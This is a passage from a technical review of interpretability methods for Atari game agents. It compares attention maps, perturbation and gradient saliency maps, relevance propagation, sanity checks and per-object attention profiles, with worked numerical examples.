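In Seaquest the player steers a submarine and shoots at fish. Enemies appear in very regular patterns, so an agent could do well by learning when to turn and fire. Mott and colleagues therefore pasted an extra fish into the frames at the start of an episode. It came from the left, which never happened at that point in training. The game engine had no record of this fish, so shots could not destroy it.

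In the altered frames, an attention head marked the fish, and the submarine moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish was still there, and the submarine turned back and fired again. The paper shows the unaltered frames alongside the altered ones. One NeurIPS reviewer called the test "extremely convincing".

The test is convincing evidence that the agent was not replaying a memorised sequence, because such an agent would not have turned towards a fish that had never appeared at that time and place. The change in behaviour must also have come through the attention heads, since the frame can affect the action only through them. The agent both highlighted the fish and used it, in the sense described for the two ghosts at a junction.

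But the test shows a response to only one new object in one game. Mott and colleagues did not vary the position of a second fish while keeping the first in place, so an agent that deals with one enemy at a time would pass the test. An agent that reacts to anything appearing to the left of the submarine would also pass. They describe a single sequence and do not report how often the agent reacted. Seaquest agents may also differ a good deal between training runs. The same design scored 547 per cent on Seaquest in the main comparison and 28 per cent in the comparison of queries.

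### What a bright place on the map can hide

Each position on the 27 by 20 grid summarises more than the patch of screen beneath it. The first layer processes squares of 8 by 8 pixels, spaced 4 pixels apart, and the second combines 4 by 4 blocks of those squares. Each position therefore covers about 20 by 20 pixels, although neighbouring positions are only 8 pixels apart. The convolutional LSTM then mixes in the adjacent positions, which widens the area to about 36 by 36 pixels.

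The recurrent layer also passes its memory to adjacent places at every step, so information can travel 8 pixels per step. In ten steps, or about two-thirds of a second of play, it can travel 80 pixels, half the width of the screen. There is no evidence that the trained agent moves information that far. But a bright spot beside a ghost may carry the position of a different ghost, or of one that was there a moment ago, and a ghost in a dark area of the attention map may still influence the decision through a bright spot nearby.

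An attention weight also doesn't show how large the value it multiplies is. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a value of length 20 with a weight of 0.1 adds twice as much to the sum as a value of length 1 with a weight of 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of the weighted value instead of the weight alone, but the maps of Mott and colleagues show only the weights.

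*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) found a large mismatch of this kind in a transformer trained on a problem in number theory. Its inputs are coefficients numbered 2, 3, 4 and so on, and the prime-numbered ones matter most. The coefficients for 11 and 13 received the most attention. But when the researchers replaced the activations for one coefficient at a time, the one for 31 had the largest effect on the output, although it received less than 0.01 of the weight in the head they tabulate. The coefficient for 11 was not among the ten with the largest effects. The attention weights were therefore a good guide to the importance of primes in general, but not to which primes mattered most. A game agent's attention map could likewise correctly highlight enemies but give the most weight to the wrong one.

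A large weighted value need not affect the action, because the second LSTM may not use it, or may use it only for the value estimate. Mott and colleagues saw signs of this split in Ms. Pac-Man when they blurred one spot of the frame at a time. The policy changed mainly when the blur was near the player, and the value estimate changed when the blur was along the longer routes that another head had marked.

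### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers who study language models have argued over the same problem since *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested it on networks that classify texts and answer questions. Most of these networks read a text in both directions with an LSTM, weight the result for each word, and base the output on the weighted sum, much as a single head does in the game agent.

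Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain the output, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to different outputs. They compared the weights with the effect of small changes to each word, using a rank correlation where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. With an LSTM, the average correlation was between 0.35 and 0.47 for most of the classification tasks. With simpler networks that process each word separately, it was between 0.65 and 0.81. They suspect the difference arises because the LSTM's output for one word may contain information about all the others.

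They also changed the attention weights while keeping everything else fixed. In one negative film review, the network put much of its attention on the word "waste". Moving that attention to "was" gave practically the same prediction, and randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. But when a few words were reliable signs of diabetes in a medical record, moving attention away from them did change the result.

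Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but dispute the conclusion drawn from the altered weights. Their objection is that Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text, and no trained network had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that the original weights can still be one explanation of an answer, even if other weights would give the same answer.

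They first checked whether the networks needed attention. On a set of news articles, a network with equal weights for all words scored 0.960 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.964 with learned weights, so this task could not be used to test claims about attention. They then trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different weights. This worked, though the weights differed less than those found separately for each text. Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simple network that processes words one at a time. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from the imitating networks, so the original weights evidently contained useful information about the words.

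Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a network's behaviour depends on the kind of explanation wanted. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one matches what the network does. Claiming that an agent tracks several enemies requires a faithful explanation. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* compares maps of agents' attention with human gaze, but a map that resembles human gaze may still be only plausible.

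Some of the criticism applies less to the game agent than to the text networks, because the agent receives the frame only through attention. Shuffling its attention weights would also do more damage, since the answer would contain the wrong positions. But the concern about the LSTM applies in full, because the agent's recurrent layer mixes information from neighbouring positions and earlier frames before the heads assign any weight.

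Later work has not settled the general dispute. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal case against attention as an explanation is wrong, and isolate a component of the attention weights that causally affects a language model's predictions. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) explains that weights can help predict the effect of removing part of an image because they control how much of that part gets through. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both 2019 positions rest mainly on experiments, and cites an overview in which the answer depends heavily on the task.

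Because the agent sees the game only through its attention heads, a low weight is more informative than a high one. A place with almost no weight in any head can contribute little directly, unless its value is very large. A highly weighted place can contribute a great deal, depending on its value and what the LSTM does with it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes that inspecting weights without intervening cannot establish causes.

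Two recent studies outside games directly compare attention with interventions. *STAR* (2026) changed the internal activations of a robot-control model and found that its attention maps still looked similar and put nearly the same share of weight on the object the robot was handling. Two networks can therefore have matching maps while computing different things. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) compares driving models' attention to objects with a measure of how much each object matters, based on what the model would have done otherwise. A game agent's attention map would need the same comparison for each enemy.

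### Sharper maps from the Interpretable Feature Extractor

Attention maps can also highlight the wrong place. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, attribute this to the overlapping windows of ordinary convolutional layers. Several windows can respond to the same object, and enlarging the layer's small output grid to screen size shifts the highlights. By their formula, windows 8 pixels wide and spaced 4 pixels apart on a 160-pixel frame can shift a highlight by about 4 pixels after a single layer.

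They found such errors in the maps of Mott and colleagues. In Space Invaders, one head marked the enemies too far to the top left, and another marked them too far to the bottom left. In the shooting game River Raid, one head put several marks around a single fuel tank, so anyone counting bright spots would have counted the tank several times.

Their alternative, the Interpretable Feature Extractor, begins with windows that do not overlap, so each place on its grid corresponds to one patch of the screen. A softmax gives each place a weight, and the network multiplies the features there by that weight. It has one attention map, while the older agent of Mott and colleagues has four. Unlike that agent's heads, it does not add the places together but passes the whole grid to ordinary convolutional layers, so two enemies can remain at separate places after the attention step.

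Pham and Cangelosi added this extractor to Rainbow, a successor of the DQN, and trained it on 57 Atari games. The sharper maps seem to have reduced performance only slightly, if at all. The agent scored 944 per cent of human level on one summary measure and 157 per cent on the other, compared with 955 and 146 per cent for a conventional network with attention. The published table labels the larger figures as medians and the smaller ones as means. These labels are probably swapped, because a few very high scores usually pull the mean far above the median in Atari.

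As with the Grad-CAM pictures, a single map covers all four stacked frames, so a moving ball leaves a trail of bright marks and can look like several objects.

Pham and Cangelosi judged the maps by eye and describe them as clear and accurate in all 57 games. They did not move or remove objects to see whether the agent's actions changed. They also took an agent trained on one of two games, Krull and Hero, and ran it on the other, where its map still picked out objects. They take this as a sign that the map is reliable on unfamiliar screens. But the agent had never learned to play that game, so a clear mark on a map may reflect what stands out on the screen more than what the agent uses.

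The opposite also happens. The project's web page, *pay attention to windows*, lists games that Mott and colleagues' agent plays well even though its attention maps look almost random, including Boxing (744 per cent of human level) and Crazy Climber (644 per cent). An agent that scores so far above human level at Boxing almost certainly responds to its opponent's position, whether or not a person can find the opponent on the map.

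Researchers still interpret attention weights as importance. Echchahed and Castro list better interpretability of an agent's decisions as one benefit of attention. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) uses the total attention to each part of the screen as a measure of its importance for the policy. In a dodgeball game, the map of its standard attention agent highlights the player and multiple enemies. The map of the paper's proposed sparse version highlights only the player's surroundings, which the paper describes as an abstraction that generalises well. If that is right, highlighting more enemies is not a sign of a better agent.

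## Saliency maps computed from a trained agent

Most Atari agents have no attention heads, but researchers can compute a saliency map for any of them. A saliency map is better evidence of what the agent uses than an attention weight is, because it measures how altering the picture affects the agent's output. How much better depends on how the picture is altered and which output is measured.

### Gradients and blurred patches

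Many game agents estimate a Q-value for each action, written Q(s, a), which is the future reward they expect after taking action a in situation s. The simplest saliency method takes the gradient of this number with respect to the pixels, also known as the Jacobian. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, describe it as a straight-line approximation to the network around the present screen s₀:

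Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀

The gradient w lists one number per pixel, the rate at which the Q-value changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter, and the map displays these numbers. The gradient may be a poor guide to the effect of larger changes, such as a ghost moving along a corridor, which changes many pixels at once and by a lot. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, object that gradients can favour changes with no physical meaning, and found the resulting maps hard to interpret. A variant called SmoothGrad reduces speckle in the map by averaging the gradients for several noisy copies of the screen.

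Greydanus and colleagues blur a small area instead. Let Iₜ be the newest frame, A(Iₜ) a blurred copy of it, and M(i, j) a soft-edged spot centred on row i and column j, with values between 0 and 1. The altered frame is

I′ₜ = Iₜ ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(Iₜ) ⊙ M(i, j)

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. At the centre of the spot the frame is blurred, and further out it fades back into the original. A ball under the spot smears into its surroundings, so the network receives less exact information about where the ball is. Covering the ball with a grey square would add edges and a colour that were not there before.

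The agent computes one number for each action, called a logit, before a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. With u for the list of logits, the score for the place (i, j) is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I₁, …, Iₜ) − u(I₁, …, I′ₜ)‖²

The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences over all actions. Greydanus and colleagues compute this for every fifth pixel in each direction, so each of their 80-by-80-pixel frames requires 256 runs of the network. They make a second map by using the value estimate in place of the logits, which lets them show what affects the expected reward separately from what affects the choice of action.

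The policy score can mark an object even when blurring it doesn't change how the agent acts, which is a problem for counting tracked objects. The score is computed from logits, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If blurring an object raises each of four logits by 1, the score is ½ × 4 = 2, although the probabilities are the same as before.

### Hiding a whole object

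A blurred spot may cover half a ghost and a piece of the maze. Iyer and colleagues find the objects first, by sliding a small picture of each kind over the screen and looking for matches. They then paint one object over in the background colour, which gives a new screen sₒ, and compute

w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

for the action the agent chose. A positive w marks a "good" object, whose presence raises the expected reward, and a negative w marks a "bad" one. The method gives one number for each ghost, and the sign preserves a distinction that squaring removes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses a pair of Ms. Pac-Man maps, one by pixel and one by object, to illustrate the difference.

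Iyer and colleagues tested the maps on 40 people. In one task, participants saw a clip of Ms. Pac-Man and three object maps, and judged whether the maps belonged to the clip. They were right in 61.0 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In a second task, they predicted the agent's next move. Those who saw object maps were right 58.0 per cent of the time and those who saw ordinary screenshots were right 56.5 per cent of the time, but the difference was not significant.

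One trial shows how a map can help people avoid a natural mistake. The agent had to choose between a cherry on the left and dots below. Three-quarters of the screenshot group predicted that it would go for the cherry, while 60 per cent of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down.

### Scoring the chosen action

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) argue that both earlier scores highlight objects that are irrelevant to the action. Their example is a chess position in which White's best move traps a black rook and the black queen. Removing White's queen lowers the value of every move, so the earlier methods highlight it even though it plays no part in the trap.

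Their method, Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA), combines two quantities. It first passes the Q-values through a softmax and measures how far the share of the chosen action â falls when the researcher alters the screen from s to s′:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

It then checks whether the alteration also reshuffles the other actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, between the shares of the remaining actions before and after. K = 1/(1 + D) is 1 if their proportions stay the same and approaches 0 as they change. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low:

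S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp)

Suppose Ms. Pac-Man is at the junction with a ghost on each side, and the agent's Q-values are 3 for down and 1 each for left and right. The table compares the three scores when a researcher removes one thing from the screen. The squared score here uses Q-values in place of logits.

| What disappears | Effect on the Q-values | Squared change, all actions | Change for "down" only | SARFA |
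|---|---|---|---|---|
| The red ghost on the left | Left rises from 1 to 4 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.59 |
| A power pellet below | Down falls from 3 to 0 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.77 |
| The score display | All three fall by 3 | 13.5 | 3 | 0 |

The squared score is highest for the score display, which has no influence on the choice. The object score of Iyer and colleagues is zero for the red ghost, although the agent would go left without that ghost. SARFA gives the most sensible ranking of the three, but its second term, K, lowers the ghost's score, which would be 0.69 if K were 1. This happens because a ghost affects the choice by making one of the other actions worse, and K lowers the score for this kind of effect.

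Puri and colleagues gave forty chess players fifteen puzzles, some with a saliency map and some without. The players solved 57 per cent of the puzzles without a map and 72 per cent with a map from SARFA. With maps from the two older methods they solved 41 and 25 per cent, so a map that marks irrelevant pieces can be worse than no map. The players' success depends on whether a map marks what a good player should look at, which may differ from what the chess program used. For the Atari games, Puri and colleagues compare the maps only visually.

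### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, does not alter the picture. It starts from the output and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this down to the pixels. If qᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer, the relevance of unit i is

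Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ) Rⱼ

If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contribute 2 and 1, it passes a relevance of 4 to the first input and 2 to the second. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the map shows how the output divides among the pixels. It does not directly show how changing a pixel would affect the output.

The rule for counting contributions affects which objects can appear in a saliency map. Beylier and colleagues count only positive contributions in most layers of their Atari agents. An enemy that only lowers a unit's activation therefore receives no relevance through that unit, even if the agent stays away because of it.

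Relevance propagation produces unusually sharp saliency maps. Beylier and colleagues compared four methods on agents trained to play their own version of Pong, with 50 agents for each variant of the game. Gradients, SmoothGrad and local blurring each assigned more than 60 per cent of the total saliency to the background, while relevance propagation assigned most of it to the objects. A sharper map is easier to assign to objects, but it doesn't necessarily match the agent's computation more closely.

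*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) used the method to follow a Breakout agent through a game. At first almost all the relevance fell on the ball, but while the agent was digging a tunnel through the bricks, it fell on both the tunnel and the ball. Later, relevance stayed on an area above the wall even when the ball was below the wall, which the paper interprets as a strategy of getting the ball up there. That area contains no object, much like the highlighted corridors in Mott and colleagues' maps of Ms. Pac-Man.

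### The Pong agent that seemed to ignore the ball

Greydanus and colleagues popularized the blurred maps by using them to explain whole strategies. They trained LSTM agents on six Atari games for 40 million frames each. For the three strongest agents, which played Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, they made saliency videos of three episodes of 2,000 frames and noted what stood out.

The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, the policy map highlighted the agent's own paddle and little else, not even the ball. After the shot, the highlight moved to the ball. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that the ball and the opponent move so predictably that the agent hardly needs to attend to them in each frame. They conclude that it had learned a precise series of actions and overfitted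 to this opponent.

Another explanation is the agent's memory. The formula blurs only the newest frame and leaves the earlier ones intact. If the ball was at height 40 two frames ago and 42 one frame ago, a network with memory can predict that it is now at 44, so blurring it there removes very little information. The paddle may be harder to predict. The agent draws each action at random from its policy, and the network receives only the picture, so only the next frame shows which way the paddle went. An agent that tracks the ball closely could therefore produce a map that marks only the paddle. The agent could also use the opponent's paddle as a proxy for the ball, which later researchers tested by altering the opponent.

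Greydanus and colleagues made a first attempt to measure the role of memory by shrinking the contents of the LSTM's memory by 1 per cent and recording how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, as expected if the memory held information about the ball. They call this result preliminary, because the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. In Space Invaders, the role of memory was less clear.

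### One alien at a time, and a ghost without a mark

The Space Invaders agent appeared to aim, but Greydanus and colleagues couldn't tell from its play alone whether it chose individual aliens or fired into dense groups. The policy's saliency map highlighted one alien, the agent shot at it, and the value estimate's map then highlighted the same alien before the points arrived. Greydanus and colleagues describe this as tracking a target. Half-trained agents appeared to fire upwards without aiming.

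This sequence suggests that the agent deals with targets one at a time, but it doesn't show how the agent selects them. An agent that fires whenever something enters the space above its ship would produce similar maps, and both the policy and value maps tended to highlight that space.

In Ms. Pac-Man, where the agents did not reach human scores, several partly trained agents responded to corridors but not to the ghosts or to Ms. Pac-Man herself. Eating dots changes the look of a corridor, and Greydanus and colleagues suggest that the agents used this change as a substitute for their own position. In one frame, the saliency map does not mark a nearby red ghost. The researchers traced the problem to the reward, which was zero when a ghost caught the agent. In the racing game Enduro, another weak agent's map marked the distant mountains but not a car that the agent should have avoided.

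The missing marks are more convincing in Ms. Pac-Man than in Pong because they fit the agents' behaviour. The Ms. Pac-Man agents were bad at avoiding ghosts, whereas the Pong agent almost never lost. Memory may still hide some of the ghosts' influence, but there is little reason to suppose that an agent tracks ghosts if it regularly runs into them.

### The hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues also tested their method on agents for which they knew what the map should show. They had a strong "expert" agent choose an action for each frame, then added hint pixels encoding this choice to the top of the picture. One group of agents learned to copy the expert from these pictures, while a control group learned the same task with random hint pixels. All the agents scored at or above the human baseline, and Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The maps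 differed clearly in all three games, and the first group's maps marked the hint pixels.

This is good evidence that local blurring can find a cue the agent relies on, but the case favours the method. The hint changes with the expert's choice, so earlier frames don't reliably contain it, and the agent can't easily recover it when the newest frame is blurred. In Pong, the agent can more easily recover the ball's position from earlier frames.

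They then showed 31 students videos of a Breakout agent from each group, first without the maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| The control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 18 of the 31 students chose the control agent, up from 11 with the plain videos alone. Every student saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may account for some of the change, but many wrote that they changed their minds because the other agent attended to the "green dots".

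The students also named the main piece of information each agent used. For the control agent, the share who named the ball fell from 41.9 to 32.3 per cent after they saw the maps. Greydanus and colleagues think this is probably because the maps reveal that agents "track several objects" at once: the paddle, the ball and the bricks. The hint experiment shows that the method can find one decisive cue, but not that agents track several objects. The researchers did not test whether three marks in one map correspond to three positions that the agent keeps separate.

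### Two signals, neither of them marked

A saliency map can also miss an object when another object carries the same information. Suppose a Pong agent's score for moving up is the larger of two signals, one from the ball and one from the opponent's paddle. Both signals are 5, and blurring an object reduces its signal to 0. Blurring either object alone leaves the score at 5, so the map for that score highlights neither.

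| What the researcher blurs | Signal from the ball | Signal from the opponent | Output | Saliency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| The ball | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The opponent | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |

Suppose an agent's output equals the larger of two signals, 5.01 from the ball and 5 from the opponent. Blurring either object alone would barely change the output, so a map made by blurring one place at a time would be dark at both. A viewer would conclude that neither object matters, although the output depends entirely on the two of them. A gradient map would mark only the ball, because a tiny change to the opponent's signal would not affect the output, even though either object could replace the other. Puri and colleagues acknowledge the general problem for SARFA, which alters features one at a time, and warn that ignoring dependencies between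 features may produce incorrect maps.

Two marks can also be misleading. Suppose the ball adds 4 to the score for moving up if it is above the paddle and subtracts 4 if it is below, while the opponent adds or subtracts 1 in the same way. The score for moving down stays at 0. With both above, the score for moving up is 5. Blurring the ball lowers it to 1, which gives a saliency of ½ × 4² = 8, and blurring the opponent lowers it to 4, which gives 0.5. Both objects have a mark, so someone counting marks would conclude that the agent tracks two objects. But the paddle follows the ball, and the opponent never decides the direction. When the ball is above, the agent gives "up" a probability of 99 per cent if the opponent is above too and 95 per cent if it is below.

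### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a minimum requirement for saliency methods, which is that a map explaining a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. In their first test, they replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps. In the second, they compared the maps of a network trained on correctly labelled images with those of a network trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise.

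Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomization test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. In both cases, the maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues point out that such maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without any training. In a game, an edge detector would outline every enemy on the screen, and its output could easily be mistaken for evidence that an agent tracks them all.

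A method can pass the randomisation test and still be inaccurate. Grad-CAM passes, but because it averages gradients over the whole grid, it can mark a ghost that has no effect on the action. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that pure noise gets an excellent result, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. The paper also compares methods by blurring the regions each one marked and measuring how far the classifier's output fell. In that comparison, Guided Backpropagation and relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient methods that had done better in the randomisation test.

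Part of the reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a plain stretch of water, the network can't respond to it, and it should be dark on an accurate map both before and after the randomisation. The black background of an Atari screen is a similar case. Binder and colleagues therefore advise against using the test to rank methods.

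*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results also depend on the task. It used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, where only one object determined the correct label. Plain backpropagation and Guided Backpropagation both passed a modified version of the test, and their maps highlighted that object. This is encouraging for claims about single targets, but an agent avoiding two ghosts is a harder case because it has two relevant objects, which often look identical.

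### A benchmark on Atari agents

Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran such tests on game agents in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They trained a DQN on each of four games and compared five methods that alter the picture, using 1,000 states per game. Two of the methods were local blurring and SARFA. The other three were occlusion, which covers a square patch in one colour; RISE, which covers random parts of the screen many times and averages the results; and LIME, which divides the screen into segments and fits a simple model to the effects of deleting them.

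The saliency maps that Greydanus and colleagues made by blurring parts of the image depended little on the weights of the output layer, which determines the action. Replacing the blur with black spots made no real difference. When Huber and colleagues scored only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on those weights, so the problem came from adding up the changes over all actions.

For their second test, they hid the whole screen and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with those ranked highest in the map. If the ranking is right, the output for the original action should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. They hid pixels with either black or random noise, and measured both the Q-value and the advantage, which is how much the action's value exceeds that of the situation in general. The results for Ms. Pac-Man depended heavily on these choices.

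| Method | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise | Q-value, black | Q-value, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (black) | 1.23 | −0.52 | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Local blurring | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| SARFA (black) | 1.70 | −0.74 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| RISE | 0.21 | −0.01 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| Random map | 0.06 | −0.22 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

SARFA maps were the best guide to the agent's choice of action when the test blacked out pixels, but were worse than a random map when the test used noise. When Huber and colleagues made the SARFA maps by blurring pixels instead of blacking them out, the result in the noise test rose to 1.12, but the maps then did about as badly as a random map in the blackout test. Each map measures how sensitive the agent is to one way of hiding parts of the screen. None of these alterations produces a screen that would appear in the game, so none shows directly how the agent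 would respond if an enemy were somewhere else.

Occlusion did best for the Q-value, but the Q-value reflects how promising the whole situation is, so a map of it is the wrong one for finding which ghosts influence a move. SARFA was the only method that never marked the score display in the maps Huber and colleagues inspected. Local blurring was only slightly better than a random map at predicting the advantage in the black test, which weakens the readings of individual Ms. Pac-Man frames. But the agents of Greydanus and colleagues had a separate policy output, so the result may not fully apply to them.

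This benchmark does not detect omitted objects like the one in the Pong example. Uncovering either the ball or the opponent would restore the full output of 5, so a map could rank one first and the other last and still get an excellent result. Atrey and colleagues conclude from their own experiments that saliency maps are best used for exploration rather than explanation.

### Random masks compared with attention maps

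*Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares intervention scores directly with attention in a vision-language-action model, a network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. The paper's Interventional Significance Score is closely related to RISE. To compute it, the researchers blur a random selection of image patches, measure the squared change in the predicted movement, and repeat this with 100 different selections. A patch's score is the average change over the selections that blurred it.

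They compared this score with the model's attention weights and with the size of the internal activations for each patch. In 1,000 episodes, they altered parts of the scene that were irrelevant to the task and checked whether each kind of map changed most when the robot's movement changed most. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Alteration to irrelevant areas | Intervention score | Attention weights | Size of activations |
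|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Inserted patches | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Texture | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Attention weights were useful, but they followed the model's behaviour less closely than the new score did. This comparison somewhat favours the new score, because both the score and the test rely on the squared change in movement.

The robot's success rate provides more independent support. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of the highest-scoring patches that lay on irrelevant things such as walls and reflections. Across 41 tasks and five random seeds, this share had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate, so the model failed more often on tasks where it relied more on the background. They tried five cut-offs for "highest-scoring" and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation. Computing the score takes 5.18 seconds per decision, compared with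 0.079 seconds for running the model once. This is too slow for controlling a robot but fast enough for studying a recorded game.

Random masks also help show whether an agent tracks several objects, because they sometimes hide two objects together. In the Pong example with two equal signals, suppose each object fills one patch and each patch has a 30 per cent chance of being blurred, the setting Zhang and colleagues chose. Hiding both objects changes the output by 5, or 25 when squared, and hiding only one changes nothing. The ball and the opponent then each get an average score of 0.3 × 25 = 7.5. An empty patch gets 0.09 × 25 = 2.25, because it is sometimes blurred when both objects are. Both objects therefore stand out from the empty patches, although blurring them one at a time would have marked neither.

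The averaged map still looks much the same whether the agent needs both objects or either one is enough. A researcher can tell these cases apart by sorting the masks that hid the ball according to whether they also hid the opponent. If either object is enough, the change is 25 when the opponent is hidden too and 0 when it is visible. If the agent needs both, hiding the ball causes a change even when the opponent is visible. Only about nine of 100 random masks would hide both objects, so a reliable comparison needs many more masks or a direct test of hiding both.

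## Scoring attention to each object across many agents

A saliency map covers one moment in one agent's game, usually a moment the researcher chose. Beylier and colleagues instead add up the saliency on each object over the same set of frames for every agent. They can then compare the totals between agents, follow them through training and check them against behaviour. They did this partly because a survey by Atrey and colleagues had found that researchers rarely test the claims they base on saliency maps.

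They call the result a hierarchical-attention profile. Their agents have no attention modules, so "attention" here means an object's share of the saliency.

### From maps to a profile

The calculation uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides an output among the units that contributed to it, in two stages. The first stage divides the agent's output among the 512 neurons of the last hidden layer and keeps the smallest group that accounts for at least 90 per cent of the total. The second traces each of these neurons back to the pixels. The score of object o is

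h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Σₚ Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

where x runs over N inputs, k over the selected neurons and p over the pixels that belong to the object. Rₖ(x) is the relevance of neuron k to the output, and Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾(x) is the relevance of pixel p to that neuron.

Suppose there is one input and two neurons, and the first neuron matters three times as much to the output as the second.

| | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Agent's paddle | Background |
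|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 (relevance 3) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Neuron 2 (relevance 1) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Score h | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | not counted |
| Share of the objects' total | 50% | 28% | 22% | – |

Ball 1's score is 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.6. Neuron 2 depends mostly on ball 2 but contributes little to the output, so ball 2's score is much lower.

Beylier and colleagues average attention scores over 50 inputs, each a stack of four frames, collected from ten untrained and ten trained agents. Every input must show all the listed objects, with none overlapping. Using the same inputs throughout prevents a weak player from getting a different profile merely because it reaches different screens. In Breakout, they also collected new inputs at each measurement and found the same overall pattern, although some scores differed partway through training.

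An earlier version of the work, *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024), used 150 inputs and averaged relevance over an object's non-zero pixels instead of summing it. This matters a great deal when objects differ in size. If the bricks cover 400 pixels with a total relevance of 2.0, and the ball covers 4 pixels with a total of 0.4, the bricks score five times as high as the ball when relevance is summed, but the ball scores twenty times as high as the bricks when it is averaged.

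When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in Pong, even networks that had not yet learned anything gave it substantially more attention. It is therefore safer to compare two agents on the same object than to compare two objects in the same agent, which may differ in size.

### Two balls and three reward designs

To see whether the profile reflects what an agent has learned to do, Beylier and colleagues gave their version of Pong three reward designs and trained 50 A2C agents on each. (A2C is a close relative of the A3C method behind the BeamRider maps.)

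| Design | Ball 1 | Ball 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +1 for getting it past the opponent, −1 for missing it | Absent |
| Distractor | As in Baseline | Bounces off both paddles and earns nothing |
| Dual | As in Baseline | Passes through the opponent's paddle; +1 for hitting it, −1 for missing it |

The two balls start in the middle of the screen and move towards the same side, one upwards and one downwards, so the agent has to choose which to hit first. After training, the Baseline and Distractor agents gave most of their attention to ball 1, while the Dual agents favoured ball 2. That preference makes sense because hitting ball 2 earns a point at once, while ball 1 earns one only if it gets past an opponent programmed to follow it. The Distractor agents still gave some attention to ball 2, although it was worthless to them.

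Beylier and colleagues then measured how clearly the reward design separates the profiles. They left out the Baseline agents, which had never seen a second ball, and compared the 100 others in pairs. Their statistic ranks all 4,950 pairs by how much the two profiles differ:

R = (r_between − r_within) / (M/2)

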